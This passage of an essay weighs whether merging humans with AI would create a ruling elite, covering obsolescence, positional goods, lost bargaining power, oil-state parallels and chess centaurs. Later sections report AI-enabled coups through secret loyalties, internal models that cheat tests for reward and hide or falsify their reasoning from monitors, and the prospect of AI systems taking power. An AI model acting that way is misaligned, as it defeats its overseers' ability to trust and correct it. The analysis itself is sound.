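If capability doubled every year and nobody could upgrade, a person who got an implant five years later than a neighbour would be 32 times as capable as the neighbour for life. Sparrow assumes only that enhancements would improve about as fast as consumer electronics, but says even this would create an "enhanced rat race". People now have perhaps 20 or 30 years at their most capable relative to others. In Sparrow's scenario they would have only two or three such years, in their early twenties, before younger people overtook them. Some would be worse off than if they had never had an implant. His example is a person who never learned to read, because an implant gave direct access to the internet, and whose implant stops working after the manufacturer goes out of business.

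This would divide society by year of birth at least as much as by wealth, a division Harari does not predict. It would also make equal provision very expensive. Sparrow argues that the state would have to replace everyone's implants every few years, rather than provide them once, to keep them near the state of the art.

Sparrow's argument depends on progress being fast and on the outdated part being inside the head. He concedes that if an implant stayed competitive for three or four decades, its owner's decline would be much like ordinary ageing. If the computer were outside the skull, the owner could keep up by changing subscriptions, since most of the intelligence in a merger would come from the AI.

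An early user whose implant becomes obsolete may keep what it helped them get. Ten years of better judgement could help them get a house, a controlling share of a company or a seat on a court, and they would not have to give these up when somebody else got a better implant. Latecomers can therefore catch up completely in ability and still be behind in wealth and position.

### Benefits that depend on being ahead

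A seat on a court is a positional good, and Harari treats ability as one too. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch contrasted positional goods with material goods, which are useful in themselves. He observed that when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes the book's definition of the positional economy, which covers work positions as well as goods and services.

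Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, argues that ability is not purely positional, although critics of enhancement often treat it that way. His example of a positional good is height. Taller men earn more and have more influence, but if everyone grew two inches nobody would gain. Health is the opposite, because one person's good health takes nothing from anyone else and may protect others from infection. Bostrom puts intelligence in between. A more intelligent person may take a job that somebody else would have had, but also enjoys being able to think better, pays more tax and might solve problems that affect everybody.

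This seems right, and the same device can have benefits of both kinds:

| Benefit of merging | Value once everyone has it | What a latecomer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering books, names and one's own past | The same | The years of waiting |
| Scientific discoveries by merged researchers | The same or greater | Little, since people can use a discovery without merging |
| Producing more at work | Partly lost if competition lowers prices and pay | Some income |
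| Getting a job ahead of another applicant | None | The job |
| Winning a lawsuit, an auction or an election | None | Whatever the winner took |

It is hard to measure how much of the benefit of enhancement comes from doing better work and how much from beating others to well-paid jobs. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1 percent for men and 3.6 percent for women. But the estimate comes from comparing people with one another, so it does not separate the two effects. If everyone gained a point, incomes might rise by much less.

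Bostrom's reply refutes the claim that enhancement would be pointless once everyone had it. It also shows that latecomers could be far better off than people are now, even if they never caught up. A patient whose cancer goes into remission has little reason to mind that the chemist who designed the drug merged two years earlier. But the objection to merger is mainly about power, which is highly positional. Bostrom himself imagines a society with a genetically privileged class and no exploitation, and still finds "something disturbing" about inequality that extreme. The spillover benefits he describes also depend on the merged continuing to pay tax and share their discoveries, which they might not do if nobody could make them.

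### Pressure to adopt

Positional benefits also put pressure on people who would rather not merge. Bostrom and Sandberg note that many people might prefer an airline or a hospital whose staff take drugs to stay alert. If passengers choose that airline, its competitors will look for pilots who take the drugs too, and pilots who don't will have trouble finding work, even if nobody forces them to take the drugs.

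This can make everyone worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two accountants are competing for a promotion worth 10 to the winner. Getting an implant means a loss of 3 in money, pain and medical risk, and a gain of 1 in benefits unrelated to the promotion.

- If neither gets the implant, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5.

- If only one gets it, that one is sure of the promotion and ends up with 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. The other gets nothing.

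- If both get it, their chances are even again and each ends up with 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

Each accountant does better with the implant whatever the other does, getting 8 instead of 5 if the other goes without it and 3 instead of 0 if the other has it. So both have the operation, and each ends up with 3 instead of the 5 they would have had if neither had it. This is what Sparrow means by a collective action problem, and it is why he suggests that people might reasonably agree to prohibit enhancements that they cannot update. Phoenix may well be right that holdouts will eventually give in to merger, but that would not show that they were glad to have the choice.

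If the implant's benefits that do not depend on being ahead were worth 4 instead of 1, both accountants would end up with 6, and competition would have pushed them into a choice that made them better off. In this example, the pressure is harmful only when those benefits are smaller than the cost.

Bostrom and Sandberg compare enhancement with literacy, an example of good social pressure. Modern societies put enormous pressure on people to read, through compulsory schooling and the penalties for being unable to, and hardly anyone objects. But learning to read does not require surgery, and no company can switch off a person's literacy or charge a monthly fee for it. These differences count against enhancement, and they would matter much more for a present-day implant in a healthy person than for a headset that its owner could take off.

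### People who refuse

Some people will refuse to merge however cheap it becomes, because of their religion, because they fear surgery or because they don't want a company to have access to their brains. One could argue that these people have not been left behind in the sense the objection means, since they were offered the technology and declined it. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that societies already leave people who deliberately avoid education to bear the consequences of illiteracy. They think support for people who refuse other enhancements may similarly decline once these are affordable and socially accepted.

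People who refuse to merge with AI have little to complain about if refusing leaves them roughly where they were, as when a man declines a better memory and keeps his job. But if his employer then replaces him with someone who has merged, other people's choices have taken away the life he chose to keep. Unlike someone who cannot pay, he could still change his mind. Even so, his choice to refuse is a weak justification for his loss when his options were a brain operation or unemployment.

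A subsidy solves the problem for people who cannot pay for an implant, at least until the next upgrade, but it does not help people who refuse one. They need jobs and public services that do not require an implant.

Bostrom acknowledges that even if genetic enhancements were free, some parents would refuse them and their children would have fewer opportunities "through no fault of their own". Most brain implants would be less of a problem, because the child could get one as an adult. But Sparrow thinks it possible that the brain would have to learn to use a device in early childhood, and in that case the child could not undo the parents' refusal by getting the device later.

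Refusing a technology does not always lead to poverty. The Amish do without cars and mains electricity, and many live well because they own farms and workshops and their neighbours buy what they make. People who refused to merge could also live well as long as they owned property and others still wanted their work.

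## Whether the majority would lose its bargaining power

Harari expects that most people's work will eventually be of no use to others, and that the majority will then lose its bargaining power. He also uses this argument against the hope that upgrades will spread to everyone, as antibiotics and vaccines did. In a conversation with Kahneman, he said twentieth-century medicine reached the masses for "peculiar reasons". Armies needed millions of fit men, and factories needed healthy workers. "Governments didn't educate and vaccinate to be nice," he wrote in a BBC article that appears on Nation.Africa as *Is inequality about to get worse?*. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, he gave the examples of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which both built hospitals and schools for the masses, though he does not think they did so out of kindness.

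He claims that governments looked after ordinary people because they needed them, and that they may well stop when the need ends. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because institutions often outlive the reasons for creating them.

### Armies, taxes and welfare

The military part of the first claim has good support. In 1828 a Prussian general warned the king that the Rhineland was supplying too few recruits because so many children worked in its textile mills, and in 1839 Prussia restricted child labour. Army doctors in some British industrial cities rejected nearly half the men they examined between 1897 and 1901. Within a decade Parliament introduced school meals and medical inspections for children. In Japan, 40 percent of young men failed the army's physical examination in 1935, and by 1938 the country had a welfare ministry and a national health insurance law.

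War also made it easier to tax the rich. The political scientists Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilisation for mass warfare led people to demand that the wealthy bear more of the cost. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War. *Taxation as Compensation*, the New Rambler Review's review of their later book, reports their finding that heavy taxes on the rich followed mass mobilisation, and that giving all men the vote does not explain them. It took a war to win people over to the moral argument that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men could at least give up some money.

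In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and traced the size of their armies to technology. Railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies, and precision weapons later made them less desirable. This fits Harari's view that ordinary people's military value was temporary.

It also allows a partial test of his second claim, since many rich countries gave up conscription decades ago. If welfare depended on mass armies, it should have shrunk. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, public social spending has instead grown from about 15 percent of GDP in 1980 to about 21 percent. Taxes on the rich did fall, and the top US rate is now 37 percent, compared with 91 percent for most of the 1950s. Welfare survived when people lost their military value, but governments still needed them as workers,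 so it might not survive if they lost their economic value too.

### Rulers who were afraid

Harari's account of schooling is weaker. Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that states turned to mass education to teach obedience after outbreaks of violence. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of her later book, notes that the vast majority of school systems came before industrialisation, so a demand for factory workers cannot be the main reason for them. In an interview with Girardot, *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking*, Paglayan gives the example of Prussia, which created its public primary schools after peasant revolts.

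A school designed to make children docile is of limited benefit to them. But if Paglayan is right, ordinary people had a second source of bargaining power, because rulers who did not need them could still fear them.

Fear of unrest can win political concessions even when the people rioting have lost their work to machines. In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported hundreds to Australia. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that riots near a constituency made its voters more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, though most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The prime minister, Earl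 Grey, said the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?*, a 2026 review of research on how democracies arise).

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. The review puts more weight on rulers' need for soldiers, and notes that most European laws on universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. A ruler can promise soldiers pensions and break the promise after the war. The vote is harder to take back, so people who gain it while rulers need them can keep their advantage after that need ends.

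### People whom nobody needed

Some groups have won help without being of much use to armies or employers. Pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich countries, although pensioners do not fight and mostly do not work. They do vote, however, and workers expect to be old one day. In April 1977 about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco. Few of them could have hurt the economy by going on strike, but they stayed for nearly four weeks, until the government signed rules against disability discrimination that it had delayed for years.

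Foreigners who receive aid are a clearer case of people without bargaining power. From 2003 the United States paid for HIV treatment for millions of people, mostly in Africa, who did not vote in its elections, pay its taxes or serve in its army. Campaigners, many of them religious, had helped persuade President George W. Bush that this was right. In January 2025 a new administration froze foreign aid, and many clinics cut their services or closed, which the patients could do very little about.

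Nazi Germany, which Harari cites for investing in useful Germans, was far worse. It murdered about 250,000 disabled people, whom Nazis called "useless eaters". After a Catholic bishop denounced the killings in August 1941, Hitler stopped the gassing programme, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means.

So people sometimes help those they do not need, and moral protest can have some effect even on a dictator. But these groups were all minorities or foreigners who could appeal to a larger public that still worked, fought and often voted, whereas a majority that was no longer needed would have no larger public to turn to.

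### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a closer comparison, because much of their money does not depend on most people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations look after people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI that replaced nearly all labour would remove the first reason. Companies would earn their money from AI and governments would tax those companies, so neither would gain much by paying for schools.

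Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one in oil states. Oil can run out, and people have to pump it, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to train them. AI would keep improving, and together with robots it could run oilfields, ministries and armies.

Oil states themselves vary enormously. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty. (*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, lists Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is wrong.)

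Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman had a serious rebellion in Dhofar province in the 1960s and 1970s, and the sultan used oil money to win people over. Omanis therefore had bargaining power even though the state hardly needed their taxes. An army of machines could remove this source of bargaining power too, because rulers would have less reason to fear a rebellion.

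Norway is the usual example of an oil state that treats its people well. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine point out that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, so Norway still needs taxpayers. Nobody knows how its institutions would hold up if work lost its value.

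Some scholars doubt that oil causes bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian rule. Badly governed countries may rely on oil because they have little else to sell. If so, Drago and Laine still have an argument about incentives but lose their main evidence for it.

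*The Intelligence Curse* concedes that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, but expects incentives to matter most in the long run. One of its examples is ancient weaponry. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. The best AI models look like bronze because they need vast numbers of expensive chips. Cheap models a year or two behind them look more like iron, which is some reason for hope.

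### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule, but AI replacements might do neither.

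Competition would push everyone to replace people with AI. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept them in charge would fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profited from AI could also use the money to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, living on investments or a basic income, but have little say in how society runs. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Even relative disempowerment would produce the politically powerless majority that Harari describes.

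Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the people in this account hardly react. He points out that machines have provoked organised resistance before, and that Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Responses would also differ between countries, and the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security might help it absorb job losses.

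This is a good reason to expect the majority to resist, but less reason to expect it to win. The writers could strike because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and shut it down before it had much effect. Resistance therefore has a better chance early on, while employers and armies still depend on people.

### The labour market in late 2026

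So far there is no useless class in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The rate would have been much higher if a large class of people had been looking for work without finding any. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking, and it stays low when people who lose good jobs take worse ones.

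Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count may be too high because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low because using AI instead of hiring graduates involves no layoffs.

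The figure that fits Harari's argument best is the share of national income that goes to employees. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that this could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (Kulveit and colleagues give a labour share of around 60 percent, but that is a broader measure, which also counts the earnings of the self-employed.)

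A falling labour share means owners' income is growing faster than workers' pay, but it does not mean workers are getting poorer or that AI is responsible. If total pay rises by 3 percent while national income rises by 5 percent, labour's share falls from 50 to about 49 percent even though workers earn more. Labour's actual share was about 58 percent around 1970 and about 53 percent in the mid-2010s, so more than half of the fall came before ChatGPT. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be rising unusually fast. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, which is near the bottom of its recent range.

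Drago and Laine also suggest looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. By this test, the American government depends heavily on people who work, since personal income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue.

All these figures come from an economy in which AI cannot yet do most jobs without people, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if it could.

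### Could people without leverage keep a basic income?

Technology leaders often answer that governments can distribute the income from AI. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent of large American companies' market value, paid in shares into a fund, and a similar tax on private land. He estimated that the fund could pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

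Such a scheme would be easy to afford if AI made the economy much larger. Paying $15,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $4 trillion, or 13 percent of today's GDP. If the economy grew tenfold, it would cost 1.3 percent. Rich countries give about 0.3 percent of their income in foreign aid to people who have almost no power over them, so this would take only about four times as much generosity. (If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, however, $15,000 would buy much less.)

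Keeping basic income payments would be harder. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, and that elites who no longer depended on the masses would have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that did not.

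Alaska shows how much such payments depend on politics. It has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, cut the payment by half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend. Alaskans could still punish politicians for the cut, but people who had lost that power would be relying on goodwill.

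Owning shares in AI companies might be safer than receiving a payment, because a government that seized a pensioner's shares would make billionaires worry about their own. But governments have often taken one group's property while protecting other people's, as the United States did with Native American land. Public ownership of AI would protect people only as long as they controlled the government. In Equatorial Guinea, the state controls the oil, and most people have benefited little from it.

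All of this favours acting early. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The history of the vote also supports this, since soldiers won lasting rights while armies still needed them. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, American workers still have bargaining power, but they would have to use it against a danger that most of them have not yet felt.

Workers in poor countries have less to bargain with. Harari told the Carnegie Council that he was not so worried about the Swedes, because their government would probably tax big companies to give its citizens a basic income. But he compared expecting the US government to tax Google and Amazon to help unemployed Bangladeshis to believing in Santa Claus. A textile worker in Bangladesh has some leverage over foreign companies because they need someone to sew their shirts. If machines did the sewing, the worker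 would lose that leverage and would have no vote in the countries where the profits went.

### What merger would change

None of this requires a brain implant. Ordinary software, robots and an indifferent government would be enough.

Merger could even help the majority bargain. If joining with AI made ordinary people worth employing again, they could again use strikes as leverage, and governments would have a reason to pay for their implants, much as they once had a reason to pay for vaccines. This is the strongest version of Musk's hope that a brain interface would solve the "usefulness problem". But the person would have to add something that the AI could not do alone, or an employer would save money by buying only the AI. The evidence on how slowly people exchange information with machines gives little reason to expect such a contribution.

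If merged people added something to what machines could do alone, but only a few people could merge, the majority would be worse off than under automation alone. Rulers would still need some humans, but only the merged ones. A small group of merged officers commanding robots would also have less in common with a crowd of protesters than conscripts do, and might be more willing to order the robots to fire.

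Harari suggests in Nation.Africa that people might also hand over power willingly, because an enhanced class really would make better decisions. People would not have that reason to hand power to a few ordinary owners enriched by automation. But skill is a poor reason to hand over power, because skilled people may not want what everyone else wants. A brilliant surgeon still needs the patient's consent for the same reason. A majority that gave up its vote would have no way to get it back if the enhanced class turned out to want something else.

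## Who would hold power: the enhanced, the owners or the AI systems

If most people lose their bargaining power, somebody else gains it. People who raise this objection to merger assume that those who merge with AI would hold the power. But the companies or governments that own the implants and AI models might rule instead, with the enhanced as their customers or employees. Or AI systems might end up in charge, and then the human elite would lose its power along with everyone else.

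Musk has argued that merging could prevent all of this, by giving power to so many people that nobody could rule the rest.

### Musk's argument that merger spreads power

Tim Urban's April 2017 Wait But Why post, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, reports that Musk sees AI as the ultimate form of power, so he most wants to avoid one person or one machine having all of it. "If everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great," Musk told Urban, but there is a problem if only one of them is Superman and he has Hitler's personality. Musk defends democracy in the same way, arguing that a philosopher king might govern better, but most dictators turn out to be horrible, so democracy is the safe choice.

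Musk had two projects for spreading the power of AI. OpenAI, which he founded with Altman and others in 2015, would publish its discoveries, so that many groups would reach powerful AI at about the same time. Neuralink would then join people to AI until there were "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". Urban adds that these people could defend themselves with AI and would keep one another in check. AI as a whole would also have such varied goals that people would be less likely to lose control of it.

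Musk's argument directly counters Harari's, in which the elite is powerful because few people have the upgrades. If Musk is right, the way to deal with a dangerous elite is for more people to merge with AI.

The first project did not go as planned, because by 2020 OpenAI had stopped publishing its strongest models. The second has a weakness already visible in Urban's article, which describes the implant as a link to "a cloud-based customized AI system". The cleverer part of each merged person would run on a company's servers, and the company could switch it off.

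| What a merged person relies on | Who would probably control it | What the controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software that decodes brain signals | The implant's maker | Change it, or stop supporting it |
| The AI model | An AI company | Alter its behaviour, replace it or withdraw it |
| Computing power | Whoever owns the data centre | Ration it or raise the price |
| Recorded brain signals | The implant's maker | Train new models on them, or hand them to a government |

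Companies already use this kind of control. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise bad ideas, and withdrew it a few days later. That July, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. Each change affected an assistant that millions of people used. If a billion people merged with the same model, a single update could push all of them in the same direction, and their decisions would be much less independent than Musk's argument requires.

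Better rules could fix some of this by letting users own their models and the computers that run them, refuse updates and take their data to another provider. Competition between providers would help too, although leaving a bad one might require another operation. But these measures would spread power just as well among people who use AI through a phone. Musk's argument depends on wide ownership of AI, and implants do little to bring that about.

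Checks and balances also work only if defending is about as easy as attacking. A billion people with equal armies might deter one another, but they could not rely on deterrence if each could design a deadly virus, because someone who wanted to die would not care about retaliation. Urban acknowledges that so much individual power would be "scary".

Musk told Urban that he did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of brain interfaces, but the technologies are arriving in that order. AI has advanced very quickly, while Neuralink still has no healthy users. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reported his forecast that healthy people could be getting implants in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, and said that it was not going to happen.

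Urban also objected that a merged person would still think vastly more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that higher bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". His reply does not explain why the computer would need the person.

### The bottleneck problem

A person merged with an AI is more capable than the AI alone only while the human part contributes something useful. AI keeps improving and the human brain does not, so a human contribution that is valuable at first can become worthless and then harmful.

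Suppose an AI gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong. The person who checks them catches half of the mistakes, but also overrules 1 percent of the decisions that were right. The error rate of the two together is:

10% × 0.5 + 90% × 0.01 = 5.9%

The person has removed about two fifths of the errors. Now suppose the AI improves until it gets only 1 percent of its decisions wrong, while the person checks them exactly as well as before:

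1% × 0.5 + 99% × 0.01 = 1.49%

With these invented numbers, the AI would do better without a person checking its decisions once its error rate fell below about 2 percent. A faster implant would let the person check more decisions in a day, but not more accurately.

Chess players have already tried competing with computers as partners. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he asked what would happen if people and computers "played as partners". In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man consulted a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

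In 2005 a chess tournament let players use any help they liked. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were unusually good at choosing which positions the programs should analyse more deeply. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, a study of human–machine teamwork, the teams in such tournaments between 2005 and 2008 outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

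Their lead was smaller than it sounds. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who analyses the quality of chess moves, compared 850 performances by these teams with 849 by computers playing alone. He judged the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger program released years after the tournaments. The teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

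Then the programs improved, and at a large open tournament in 2017 a computer playing alone came first, while the best human–computer team came third. The change is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and are allowed to use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes how he won the 32nd world championship. In 2017 he could still win by research, and he beat the Russian champion with an idea that programs missed because it seemed to lose a piece when they searched only a few moves ahead. But after programs based on neural networks arrived, he took the world title with only two wins, one of them the result of a clerical error. In an earlier era, Hans Berliner had won the title with 12 more wins than losses.

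The next final was even closer, with 126 of its 136 games ending in draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The other ten were wins only because one player, a former world champion, died. Ten people shared the title. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98 percent and describes a new scoring system meant to separate the players again.

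For roughly 20 years after Deep Blue, people working with chess computers could still improve on the computers' play, but the equivalent period could be much shorter in other fields. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying in February 2026 that the period in software engineering "may be very brief".

Chess may exaggerate the problem. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so the results partly show that everyone has reached the limit of how well chess can be played, and law and business have no such limit. The rules of chess also never change, and everything that matters is on the board. In business, a manager may know that a supplier is lying because of something the supplier said at dinner. An AI cannot use that information until somebody tells it, though the manager could do that without an implant.

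The draws also give some reason for hope. Edwards notes that most players can afford powerful programs, and the result is a ten-way tie, with no sign of a ruling class. This supports Musk's view that equal tools can make people more equal, but it also suggests that with unequal tools, the better computer would decide the game, regardless of who used it.

### Rule by the enhanced

For merged people to rule, an implant would have to make its user much more capable than someone using the same AI without one. Merged people would also have to stay ahead of AI working alone for long enough to take power, and then keep it without depending on anyone who could switch off their implants.

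No implant has yet met the first condition in a healthy person. Chess suggests that the second condition would hold only for a while, and if AI progress continues at its present speed, that period may end before the implants are ready. The third is doubtful for anyone who rents the AI part of their mind from a company.

Enhanced people could avoid depending on an AI company by owning it. If Elon Musk had an implant, for example, it would be hard to cut him off from xAI's models. But his shares and his control of the firm would protect his access, and he has those without an implant.

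An enhanced elite could also be made up of different people from the ones Harari had in mind. In chess, a talent for the ordinary game did little to predict a talent for playing with a computer. If merging worked similarly, some of today's rich and clever people would be bad at it, though the rich ones could hire people who were good at it, as they already hire lawyers.

The enhanced might still matter a great deal as a privileged class beneath the rulers. Mid-ranking officers and engineers with implants could earn high salaries, look down on everyone else and have an interest in keeping the system going. Such a class could make life worse for most people.

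### Rule by the owners

The bottleneck problem threatens people whose power comes from their ability, but not those whose power comes from being obeyed. A king can command generals who are better at war than he is, and the owner of an AI system can give it orders even if the owner can add nothing to its work.

For owners to rule, a few of them would need to control AI much better than everyone else's. The AI would have to obey them and be able to replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Courts, rival companies and other governments would also have to fail to stop them.

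Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person could seize power without their consent.

The report identifies three dangers. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might persist when those systems help build later ones and when armies or ministries adopt them. And a few people could keep the best systems to themselves, gaining an enormous advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design. To prevent this, the report recommends that developers train AI to refuse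 to help with coups, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that several independent groups share access to the strongest systems.

None of these routes to power involves a brain implant, but merger could make a coup easier if it spread through an army. The soldiers in Moscow could refuse because their judgement was their own. An officer whose implant supplied battlefield information and advice would find it harder to refuse if the person planning the coup also controlled the implant's AI. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs while building the models that such devices would use, and it expects "AI operating systems" to interpret what users of brain interfaces intend. That is a sensible way to deal with noisy signals, but it means that software controlled by someone else would affect how the user's intentions were interpreted.

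There is already evidence that a few people could keep the best AI to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and found that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use and give outsiders access only through particular products.

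The two companies are withholding the models for safety reasons, and there is no evidence that either plans to seize power. But whatever the motive, a customer who merged with AI under these conditions would get the second-best model, while an employee with just a keyboard could use the best. That gap may matter more than the one between paid tiers, because customers cannot close it by buying a better subscription.

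Releasing every model would also give dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Sharing access among several independent groups, the middle course in *AI-Enabled Coups*, seems better than either, though somebody would still have to choose the groups.

The owner could also be a state. In September 2026, Bettelheim reported on an analysis by a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security. The commission warns that China is overtaking the United States in making and selling brain interfaces and in collecting data from them, which could affect military strength and the training of AI models. China has made the technology a national "future industry", alongside quantum computing and 6G. In the United States, new treatments for neurological conditions take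 more than 11 years on average to win approval. The commission wants a clearer path to market and a way for public insurance to pay for the devices.

The commission's job is to look for threats of this kind, and so far the devices only treat patients. If either country starts enhancing healthy people, the first users may well be soldiers. Bettelheim mentions that operators might eventually control swarms of drones by thought. These people would be enhanced, but they would also be under orders, and the army would own the devices in their heads.

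Rivalry makes it harder for one company or country to dominate the world, but it doesn't spread power within a country. A Chinese AI monopoly would do little to protect Americans from an American one. A government that fears falling behind also has a reason to support its largest AI companies, and to go easy on them when they resist rules on safety or access.

### Rule by AI systems

The owners can rule only if their AI systems obey them. If the systems stop obeying once they are capable enough to run armies and companies, the owners lose power, and so do any merged people whose human half can't control the AI half.

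The evidence that this could happen is more direct than it was in 2017. People told Mills that the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch the cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version to satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

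These accounts of tests are anonymous, and a model that cheats on a test would not necessarily try to govern people. The internal models have also not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Still, a company that cannot reliably control a model in its own laboratory has little basis for promising to control its successors.

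Musk argues that merging would remove the conflict. He told Urban that in a tight enough symbiosis the AI would be part of you rather than "other". It would serve the cortex, the part of the brain that reasons, much as the cortex already serves the limbic system, the older part that produces hunger, fear and desire. This argument is better than it looks, because people use much of their intelligence to get food, sex and comfort, which shows that a cleverer system can serve desires produced by a simpler one.

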